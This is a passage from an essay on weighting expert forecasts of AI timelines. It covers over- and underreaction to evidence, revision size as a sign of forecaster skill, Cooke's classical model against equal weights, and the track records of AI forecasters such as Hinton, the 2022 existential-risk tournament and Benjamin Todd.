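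A simple formula fits the average response, where *B* is the true Bayes factor and ln is the natural logarithm:

ln(Bayes factor as perceived) = 0.88 × (ln *B*)^0.76

Here is what it would mean for an expert who starts at 20%.

| Evidence | Correct new forecast | Typical reaction |
|---|---|---|
| One piece with a Bayes factor of 1.2 | 23% | 24% |
| One piece with a Bayes factor of 9.3 | 70% | 56% |
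| Twelve independent pieces of 1.2, one at a time | 69% | 82% |

The typical person stops well short of 70% after seeing one very strong piece of evidence, but goes well past it after seeing a dozen weak pieces one at a time, without ever making a revision that looks abrupt. The last row assumes that people repeat the same mistake each time and never check the total. Participants in the card experiment who saw three cards at once gave too little weight to the number of cards, so someone who reviews a year of news in one sitting might revise too little instead.

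This could explain why most tournament forecasters would have done better with larger revisions. They revised about once per question, so a typical revision probably had to reflect weeks of news, which may together have been fairly strong evidence.

The pattern also appears outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after various events in a game. The fans overreacted to early baskets, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to late ones, which can decide the game. Betting prices from about 260,000 sporting events also went from moving too much to moving too little, as did about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Option prices moved too much when the outcome was months away, and the excess disappeared or reversed in the last two weeks.

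AI timelines are much further from being settled than any of these. Most of this month's AI news is weak evidence about whether a milestone will arrive by 2040, so we should expect people to overreact to it. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model that also predicts overreaction in complex settings, and the future of AI is a very complex one.

The type of judgment may matter too. In an experiment reported in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), people reacted too little to information when working out the underlying situation, and too much when revising a forecast. Someone forecasting AI timelines has to do both. After a report like METR's, an expert might raise their estimate of the current pace of progress too little, but still move their predicted arrival date too far.

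Experts may make smaller errors than these participants. In the card experiment, people with more practice at the task or better scores on a short reasoning test came closer to the correct answers. But market prices showed the same pattern with real money at stake, so expertise probably doesn't remove it.

### Other signs of skill

Atanasov and Himmelstein compared revision patterns with other ways of spotting good forecasters, using the same 515 people. A positive correlation means that people who scored higher on a measure were less accurate.

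| Measure | Correlation with Brier scores on other questions |
|---|---|
| Past Brier scores | 0.74 |
| Distance from the crowd's forecast | 0.60 |
| Size of revisions | 0.45 |
| Frequency of revisions | −0.32 |
| Excess movement | 0.30 |
| Reasoning tests | −0.27 |
| Political knowledge | −0.10 |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Past scores were the best guide to skill, but both they and excess movement require outcomes. The best measure available before any question is settled was the squared distance between a person's forecasts and the crowd's. It works because the crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members.

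Revision size had a correlation of 0.66 with distance from the crowd, so the two measures share much of their information. Atanasov and Himmelstein combined the measures that don't need outcomes in a regression that drops any that add too little. Distance from the crowd, measured on first forecasts only, had coefficients of 0.137 and 0.098 in two runs. Revision size had coefficients of 0.004 and 0.040, so its separate contribution was small and unstable. The coefficient for revision frequency was steadier, at about −0.03 in both runs.

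Distance from the crowd is a poor way to judge an abrupt revision. In the earlier pool of five, the other four forecasts average about 19%. When the fifth expert says 20%, the squared distance is almost zero, tied for the best in the pool. After the move to 70%, it is 0.26, by far the worst. If the aggregator uses this distance to set person weights, any expert who breaks with the group immediately loses influence, even if that expert is right and the group is slow to update. Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that such measures may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views.

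An aggregator could avoid this bias towards the group by measuring the distance only on questions other than the one the expert has just revised. The size of revisions doesn't have this bias, because a large move into agreement with the group counts the same as a large move away from it.

### From 81 days to decades

Atanasov and Himmelstein consider how these measures might work in an imagined tournament on existential risks, such as human extinction, with questions lasting up to 100 years. They expect distance from the crowd to be the most useful measure, followed by behaviour such as revision patterns, with past accuracy of little use early on. Their guess is reasonable, but there are several reasons to doubt that results from real tournaments apply to AI timelines.

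The most serious caveat is about the type of question. In 73% of the tournament questions that Atanasov and colleagues could classify, timing mattered and the status quo held, usually because an event did not happen by its deadline. On these questions the coefficient for revision size was 0.087. On the rest, which included the events that did happen, it was 0.028, with a standard error of 0.022, so the true figure could be zero. This second estimate is rough because only 165 people had answered enough of those questions.

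The difference makes sense because, as in the earlier deadline example, a good forecast slides towards zero if nothing happens, so most large jumps are false alarms. If the event does happen, a good forecast may have to jump. For a question about whether an AI milestone will arrive by 2030, treating large revisions as a sign of low skill therefore works best if the milestone doesn't arrive by then, which is what the experts disagree about.

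Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are much more common, as in professional sports, or in drug trials, where data arrive rarely but are very informative. They doubt that slow-moving events explain their own results, because the tournament covered the Arab Spring and the Greek debt crisis. Still, METR's report on Anthropic was more like the results of a drug trial than a new opinion poll, because outsiders got its conclusions all at once.

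The comparison of first and last forecasts is also harder to apply. In the tournament, people often made their last forecast when a question was close to being settled. An AI expert's latest forecast may come decades before the outcome, so in some ways it is more like an early forecast. During the first third of a question's life, people who made large revisions were clearly less accurate, with a coefficient of 0.101. In the final third there was no difference. If AI timelines are still in their first third, a habit of large revisions may count against the new forecast more than one would infer from the figure of 0.044.

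Infrequent revisions are weaker evidence of inattention among AI experts than among tournament forecasters. A tournament forecaster could revise in seconds, so one who rarely did was probably not paying attention. An AI expert may think about timelines every day but publish a new date only once a year, which makes their revisions look larger.

A forecaster's skill may not last. The correlation of 0.74 comes from random halves of the same questions, so both halves cover the same years. People's accuracy rankings correlated at only about 0.4 from one tournament season to the next. In a 2005 study of political experts by Philip Tetlock, one of the leaders of the Good Judgment Project, calibration on short-range questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on long-range questions. Some skill carries over to longer questions, but a revision pattern that predicts short-range accuracy will predict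 long-range accuracy less well.

### One large revision is not a habit

All these results describe averages over many revisions. People in the study had revised on 43 questions on average, so each half contained about 21. A standard formula in psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives a rough idea of how reliable the average would be with fewer questions. If *r* is the reliability of one question, then

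reliability of *n* questions = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A reliability of 0.79 with 21 questions implies about 0.15 for a single question. The correlation with accuracy also falls in proportion to the square root of the reliability.

| Questions with revisions | Reliability of average size | Expected correlation with Brier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

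A correlation of 0.20 means revision size on one question would explain about 4% of the variation in accuracy between people, compared with 20% for a habit measured over 21 questions. The 4% is probably too high for a single revision, because people who revised on a question often did so more than once.

Kokotajlo's record shows how little an aggregator can learn from a single topic. His revisions look large in years, but the tournament measured revisions in percentage points. To compare the two, we can take his median date before each revision, by which he gave a 50% chance of arrival, and see how much the revision changed that probability. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, cutting the time remaining until the median by a factor of 1.5 raises the probability by 15 points, from 50% to 65%.

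On this basis, the six revisions tabulated earlier average about 20 points, the same as the average for tournament participants. Without the uncertain one from 2020, they average about 16, between the averages for ordinary participants and superforecasters. The November 2026 revision was at least 23 points, only slightly larger than a typical change in the tournament.

These revisions also took place over six years rather than a few weeks, so more news came out before each one. They don't suggest that Kokotajlo habitually makes unusually large revisions. But they aren't much evidence that he is a good forecaster either, because they all concern the arrival of advanced AI and so are closer to one question than to 21.

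## Performance weights against equal weights

Once an expert has a track record, revision patterns add little evidence about their skill, but an aggregator still has to turn the record into weights. The best-developed method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in 1988. Analysts have used it to pool experts' judgments on volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and food-borne disease, where people often have to make decisions before the outcome is known. Since at least 2008, researchers have disputed whether it beats a simple average.

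### From seed questions to weights

The analyst first asks each expert a set of seed questions, often about ten, from the expert's own field. The experts must not know the answers in advance. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. For example, an expert asked what the best AI model will score on some test in December might say 40, 60 and 80. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, and the expert has given them probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

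The statistical accuracy score compares those probabilities with where the true answers fell. If *N* is the number of seed questions, *s*ₖ the share of true answers in bin *k*, and *p*ₖ the probability the expert gave that bin, then

*T* = 2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + … + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)]

where an empty bin adds nothing. *T* is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by bad luck. Cooke reads it off a standard statistical curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten seeds, it works out like this:

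| True answers in each bin, lowest to highest | *T* | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 1, 8, 1, 0 | 7.6 | 0.06 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The expert in the last row is badly overconfident, with six of ten answers outside their 90% ranges. The expert in the fourth row has reasonable ranges but nearly always guesses too high.

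The information score measures how narrow the expert's distributions are. For each question, the analyst takes a range that covers the true answer and every expert's percentiles, and adds 10% at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of this range that lies in bin *k*, then

information = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + … + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄)

averaged over the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who says 40, 60 and 80 scores 0.56, and one who says 50, 60 and 70 scores 1.15, so halving the width roughly doubles the score.

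Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. Here are three experts with a cutoff of 0.01.

| Expert | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.0005 | 2.5 | 0.00125 | 0 |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges but gets no weight. Accuracy scores within a panel often differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a few times, so accuracy largely determines the product of the two. Without a cutoff, C would still get only 0.3% of the weight, but a cutoff of 0.06 would give all of it to A.

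Analysts usually choose the cutoff that gives the pool the highest product of accuracy and information on the seeds. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* that this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

### Clemen's challenge

By 2006, analysts had completed 45 studies with the classical model. Its pools scored higher than equal weighting in 44 of them, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives two reasons to discount this result. The comparison measured success with the model's own formula, and it reused the seed questions that had set the weights.

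Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the advantage holds on other questions and whether the scoring gives experts a reason to be honest about each question. Cooke's scoring rewards honesty only in the long run, over many questions. In the table of accuracy scores, an expert whose ranges catch all ten answers scores 0.55, but could raise this to 0.83 by deliberately giving one range far too high and one far too low.

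Clemen tested the model on new questions by removing one seed question at a time, setting the weights with the rest, and using the weighted pool to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to performance weights would happen 21% of the time.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's results and confirmed them, but argued that removing one seed question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Removing a question raises the weights of the experts who got it wrong, so the pool used to predict it leans towards their answers.

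*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) uses a coin to show how leaving out one observation at a time can penalize performance weights. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, and each gets a weight proportional to the probability they gave the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails, the experts have equal weights, so the pool gives heads 50%, just as equal weighting would. If one tail is left out, the first expert gets four times the second one's weight, and the pool gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. A missing head also gets 32%, so predicting each of the ten tosses from the other nine makes the results almost 90 times less likely than predicting 50% every time.

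The example makes the problem with Clemen's test look worse than it is, because it uses a sequence with exactly as many heads as tails. Across all the sequences a coin might produce, leaving out one toss gives, on average, a fair estimate of how well weights based on nine tosses would predict a tenth. The classical model is harder to analyse because it scores all the answers together.

Cooke's own test avoided the problem. He took 13 studies with at least 16 seeds each, split each study's seeds in half, and used each half to set weights for predicting the other. Performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons, and Cooke put the probability of this happening by chance at about 0.1%. But the two halves of a study involve the same experts, so their results aren't independent. Performance weights won both halves in nine studies, lost both in two and split the other two. If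 we count only the 11 studies with a clear winner, the probability is about 3%, which is still decent evidence for performance weights.

### Cross-validation on a larger scale

Later researchers reanalyzed the same data and disagreed. Lin and Cheng removed one seed at a time and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference in a later analysis of 40. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every way of splitting each study's seeds into a set for choosing weights and a set for testing them. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 45 of 62 studies.

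*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) applied Eggstaff's method to 33 newer, better funded and better documented studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 on the questions used to set the weights. For the held-out test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over all such splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on this test. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

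| Test | Questions held out | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | One fifth | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | One fifth | 42 of 49 studies |

These tests overlap, and the last includes the 33 studies from the row above it. Cooke took part in three of the five tests, but this is less of a concern because the data are public.

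### Narrower but less accurate

All the later tests in the table use a combined score, which is accuracy times information. Performance weights raised this score by narrowing the distributions, but they lowered held-out accuracy. In Colson and Cooke's test, held-out accuracy was about 75% of the equal-weight figure, while information was about twice as high. Across the 49 studies, mean held-out accuracy was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights.

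Whether that is a real gain depends partly on the number of test questions. In a study with ten seed questions, holding out a fifth leaves only two for testing, too few to expose an overconfident forecaster. Suppose a perfectly calibrated expert says 40, 60 and 80 on questions like the one above, and a rival says 50, 60 and 70. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the rival's 90% ranges will contain the true value only about 60% of the time. The table gives their average scores. The five-question accuracies come from Cooke's simulations.

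| Test questions | Calibrated: accuracy | Calibrated: product | Overconfident: accuracy | Overconfident: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The overconfident expert outscores the calibrated expert on a two-question test but falls slightly behind on a five-question test. So the 26 wins in 33 studies probably overstate the advantage of performance weights. When Colson and Cooke held out half the seed questions instead of a fifth, performance weights won in 22 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

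Besides narrowing the pool's ranges, performance weights seem to have favored experts who knew more. In the example, halving the width of well-calibrated ranges cuts accuracy by about 40% on a two-question test. The performance-weighted pools doubled their information but lost only about 25% of their accuracy.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average accuracy would be above the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. They estimate that experts in about a fifth of panels may have been interchangeable. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better at answering seed questions, but it can't show that they are also better on the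 questions each study was meant to answer.

Rongen and colleagues used five measures of accuracy on the 49 studies. Performance weights did better on four of them and equal weights on the fifth, which also rewards overly wide ranges. All these comparisons used the same questions that set the weights, so they show that the result doesn't depend much on the accuracy measure, but they leave Clemen's objection unresolved.

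Another result from Cooke and colleagues may be more useful for pooling AI timelines. They compared three ways of getting a single estimate from a panel. Averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.46 times as large as averaging their distributions with equal weights and taking the median, and 1.65 times as large as doing the same with performance weights. For example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the pooled distributions had medians close to 200.

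Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling whole distributions, and performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12%. That figure is probably too high, because the weights were based on the same questions used to measure the error. For an aggregator who has been averaging median years, switching to whole distributions is a higher priority than adding performance weights.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

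Economists call the surprising success of simple averages the forecast combination puzzle. Weights that would be best if we knew them exactly often do worse than equal weights when we have to estimate them.

Take two experts with independent errors that average zero, and let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be their average squared errors. With no correlation, Bates and Granger's formula from earlier gives the first expert a best weight of *w*\* = *v*₂/(*v*₁ + *v*₂), and using some other weight *w* instead adds

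extra squared error = (*v*₁ + *v*₂) × (*w* − *w*\*)²

The error added by a wrong weight is proportional to the square of its distance from the best weight, so a slightly wrong weight adds very little error. If the second expert's squared error is 1.5 times the first's, the best weight for the first expert is 0.6, and equal weights increase the pool's squared error by only 4%. If the errors follow a bell curve, a weight estimated from *n* seed questions will typically miss the best weight, *w*\*, by about 2*w*\*(1 − *w*\*)/√*n*. With ten seed questions that is 0.15, while equal weights miss by 0.1.

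| Second expert's squared error, relative to the first's | Best weight on the first | Extra error from equal weights | Seeds needed to do better than equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.60 | 4% | About 23 |
| 2 times | 0.67 | 13% | About 7 |
| 4 times | 0.80 | 56% | 2 |

Performance weights are useful when some experts are much worse than others, but they mostly reflect noise when the experts are similarly accurate. Larger panels need more seed questions because they have more weights to estimate.

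Several reviews and theoretical papers support this explanation. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes work showing that estimated weights are often further from the best weights than equal weights are, and adds that sudden changes in what is being forecast make the problem worse. *Forecast combinations* (2022) reviews over 50 years of research and reports that even the best possible weights often gain too little to offset the estimation error. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), two sets of weights are hard to distinguish with standard tests because variation in the forecasts obscures the difference. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends the theory from single numbers to whole distributions, and treats equal skill as a plausible default when the aggregator is unsure who is better.

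Classical-model weights can be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them that weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions were left out.

Critics and defenders disagree about whether ten seeds are enough, partly because they want to detect different things. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments. Cooke considers a much larger difference, between a perfectly calibrated expert and one whose 90% ranges contain the true value 60% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher accuracy score 24% of the time with five seeds and 14%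 with ten. Ten seeds are therefore usually enough to expose severe overconfidence, but too few to rank experts who are almost equally good.

A recent test on panels of language models also fits this pattern. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that equal averaging was competitive when every model was strong, and that Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when the panel included unreliable models.

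Performance weights may do better without the optimized cutoff. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated eight experts who answered 20 seeds, then used the resulting pools to predict 40 new quantities. With the standard accuracy score and no cutoff, performance weights had 16% to 19% less error than equal weights. With the optimized cutoff, their error ranged from 6% lower to 1% higher than that of equal weights, as nearly all the weight went to one or two experts.

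Geopolitical tournaments provide evidence against equal weights. The Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters by past performance from more than 3,000 participants. Colson and Cooke describe this as giving zero weight to 98% of them, and see it as support for performance weights. Selecting forecasters this way is a less direct test than comparing weighted and unweighted averages of the same forecasts. Still, among the tournament forecasters discussed earlier, who answered far more questions than a typical Cooke panel, past accuracy best predicted accuracy on other questions. With hundreds of resolved questions, weights can reflect much smaller differences in skill.

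### When one of the experts revises

Suppose experts A, B and C all give a 20% chance that an AI milestone will arrive by the end of 2030, and one of them moves to 70%. The classical model weights experts by their answers to seed questions. Those answers haven't changed, so the weights stay the same, and the pool moves further if the expert who revised has a higher weight.

| Expert who moves to 70% | Weight | New pool |
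|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 62% |
| B | 0.16 | 28% |
| C | 0 | 20% |
| Anyone, with equal weights | 0.33 | 37% |

Under the model, revising a forecast neither raises nor lowers an expert's weight. The analyst has to ask new seed questions to find out whether the expert now deserves a different weight. Suppose B's accuracy on the new questions rises from 0.05 to 0.4 and B's information score falls from 1.5 to 1, while the other experts' scores don't change. B and A then have equal weights, and the pooled forecast rises from 28% to 45%.

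But a change like this could easily be luck. With ten seeds, an expert whose true answers fall 1, 8, 1 and 0 in the four bins has an accuracy of 0.06. If two of the answers just below the expert's median had landed just above it, the accuracy would be 0.49. A single new round of seeds is therefore weak grounds for changing anyone's weight.

A popular version of the model is an exception, because its weights do respond to revisions. It uses item weights, which multiply an expert's accuracy on the seed questions by the information in their answer to the question being pooled, so an expert who narrows their timeline immediately gains weight on that question.

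This creates a bias towards early dates if the analyst measures information in years. Suppose an expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a milestone are 4, 16 and 48 years away, and a revision cuts them to 1, 4 and 12. On a background range from half a year to 60 years away, the information score rises from 0.20 to 1.48. The expert now counts for about seven times as much relative to the others, although the revision simply divided every percentile by four. Cooke's model also allows a logarithmic scale, on which the score would drop slightly, from 0.40 to 0.35. The logarithmic scale is therefore the better choice when using item weights for timelines.

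The same formulas could also help set the revision weight. The classical model can score any source of distributions, and researchers have used it to combine COVID-19 forecasting models. An aggregator could therefore treat the expert before and after the revision as two forecasters. If both answered the same seed questions, and the earlier version scored 0.05 for calibration and 1.5 for information while the later one scored 0.4 and 1, the later forecast would get a revision weight of 0.84. The comparison would favor the later version, though, because it would have had more recent news about the seed questions.

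### What a timeline panel would need

Each expert would have to give percentiles for both the milestone and the seeds. A public statement such as "50% by 2030" isn't enough, because the accuracy score depends on how often the truth falls outside the expert's 90% ranges. The experts would also have to answer the same seeds at around the same time, because scores from different seeds aren't directly comparable and someone who answers a month later may know more.

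The panel would need at least ten seed questions, and probably more than 20 if the experts are similarly skilled. It is difficult to find enough AI questions that have resolved, and also difficult to find ones that are independent. If AI progresses much faster in one year than anyone expected, the true answers to a dozen benchmark questions may all fall in the experts' top bins. The accuracy score counts this as a dozen separate mistakes, although the experts may have made only one, which was to underestimate that year's progress.

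Calleo estimated that in three studies of political violence, terrorism and oil markets, sets of 18 to 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimates depended on how Calleo modeled the connections between questions. Adding more seeds of the same kind helps only up to a point. If every pair has a correlation of at least ρ after accounting for what the experts know, the effective number of seeds stays below about 3.7/ρ, which is 15 when ρ is 0.25 and 7 when ρ is 0.5. A panel should therefore mix benchmark scores with questions about subjects such as company revenue, chip production, regulation and employment, and report the effective number of seeds alongside the actual number.

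Calleo also proposes corrected accuracy scores that are fairer to calibrated experts. In the simulations, these scores didn't improve the pool and sometimes made it slightly worse, because the ordinary score's excessive penalties fell mostly on experts who were miscalibrated. Choosing varied seed questions is probably a better remedy than adjusting the scores.

The hardest requirement for performance weights is that skill on the seed questions carries over to the milestone. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of expert judgment in clinical trials, notes that seed questions only make sense if performance on them is highly correlated with performance on the target questions. In that field, equal weighting was the most common way of averaging experts' judgments. A timeline panel would have to assume a similar correlation between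 questions that resolve within months and one that may take decades, and cross-validation on the seed questions can't test that assumption.

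## Track records in AI forecasting

A timeline panel would need new seed questions, but AI forecasters have already answered many questions that have since resolved. The older answers are mostly dates for human-level AI, from books, papers and interviews. Since 2022, tournaments and surveys have added short-range forecasts with known outcomes, which allow a rough comparison of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders.

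### Fame and the older record

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, classifying 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert. The two groups looked almost identical, with 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert ones placing AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the reported similarity between expert and non-expert predictions to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. The column they had read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on something like a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three other well-known forecasters therefore appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field, the groups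 did differ.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The samples behind these percentages are small. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still repeated the original finding ten years after the correction.

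Neither version measures accuracy. Human-level AI did not exist by 2012, so all 15 predictions whose dates had passed were failures. A prediction of 2060 could not yet have failed, however poor the reasoning behind it.

Geoffrey Hinton's best-known forecast has resolved. Lohr (2025) recalls in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that Hinton argued in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Hinton gave ten years as the upper limit and that the average US radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025.

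How wrong Hinton was depends on what he was forecasting. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks him wrong because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But headcount shows whether hospitals still need radiologists, while Hinton's forecast was about whether AI would outperform them. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

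If "completely obvious" means 95%, Hinton's radiology forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. Hinton knew neural networks as well as anyone, but the future of radiology also depended on how hospitals work. His miss is a good reason not to accept a famous expert's certainty, particularly about how quickly other people will use a technology, but one miss can't show that famous experts forecast worse than obscure ones.

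### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most useful source of accuracy scores by forecaster group. It ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, some superforecasters and others specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

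Four of them concerned AI. Three asked about scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which it did in July 2025. The institute gives the probabilities that each group had put on the actual outcomes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

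| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave about 2.5 times as much probability to what happened. The superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, which earns a Brier score of 0.95. That is slightly worse than the score for Hinton's forecast about radiologists, which overestimated progress.

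Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, so pooling helped far more than choosing the most accurate group would have.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The pooled median may have beaten the first rule but not the second. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, an aggregator should compare any AI forecaster with a trend line before crediting them with skill.

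### A famous open problem

The largest recorded miss concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

| Forecasters | Forecast made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | 27 years away, or about 2050 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
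| Experts on the LEAP panel | 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Benjamin Todd | Probably 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |
| Metaculus users | June 2026 | Median of December 2035 |

The December 2024 figure comes from a survey, cited by Todd, of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. They expected a result to take about 29 years, but OpenAI published it in less than two. The earlier figure, for the same kind of problem, comes from VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

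The other rows used different criteria. LEAP is the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. The 60% in its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), was for AI solving a problem or substantially helping to solve one, which is an easier test. The 20% appears in AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter, because it requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Todd says formal validation of OpenAI's solution could take several years. The Metaculus question had only 17 forecasters.

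Todd is a well-known proponent of early AGI, but his 7% was no bolder than the researchers' forecast. If the chance is the same every year, a 7% chance over about two years implies a median about 19 years away. He had expected AI to be much better at hard problems with known answers than at finding new ideas. Few people predicted the result, but Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did so in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

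Armstrong and Sotala warned in 2012 that problems needing a new insight are much harder to date than those needing only more work. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a major problem. If general AI also depends on new insights, the researchers' 28-year error is a better guide to the uncertainty in AI timelines than the much smaller errors on benchmarks.

### Todd's comparison

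Todd's October 2026 review found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders expected advances only slightly too early. Todd suggests that anything the company leaders expected within six months would typically have taken six to 18 months.

He also scored himself. He had joined LEAP in August 2025 and made what he calls rushed forecasts.

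| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of programming task AI completes 80% of the time | Most people: 3 hours by end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
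| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most people: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd predicted faster progress on the two tests than most forecasters did, but still greatly underestimated it. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, although a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

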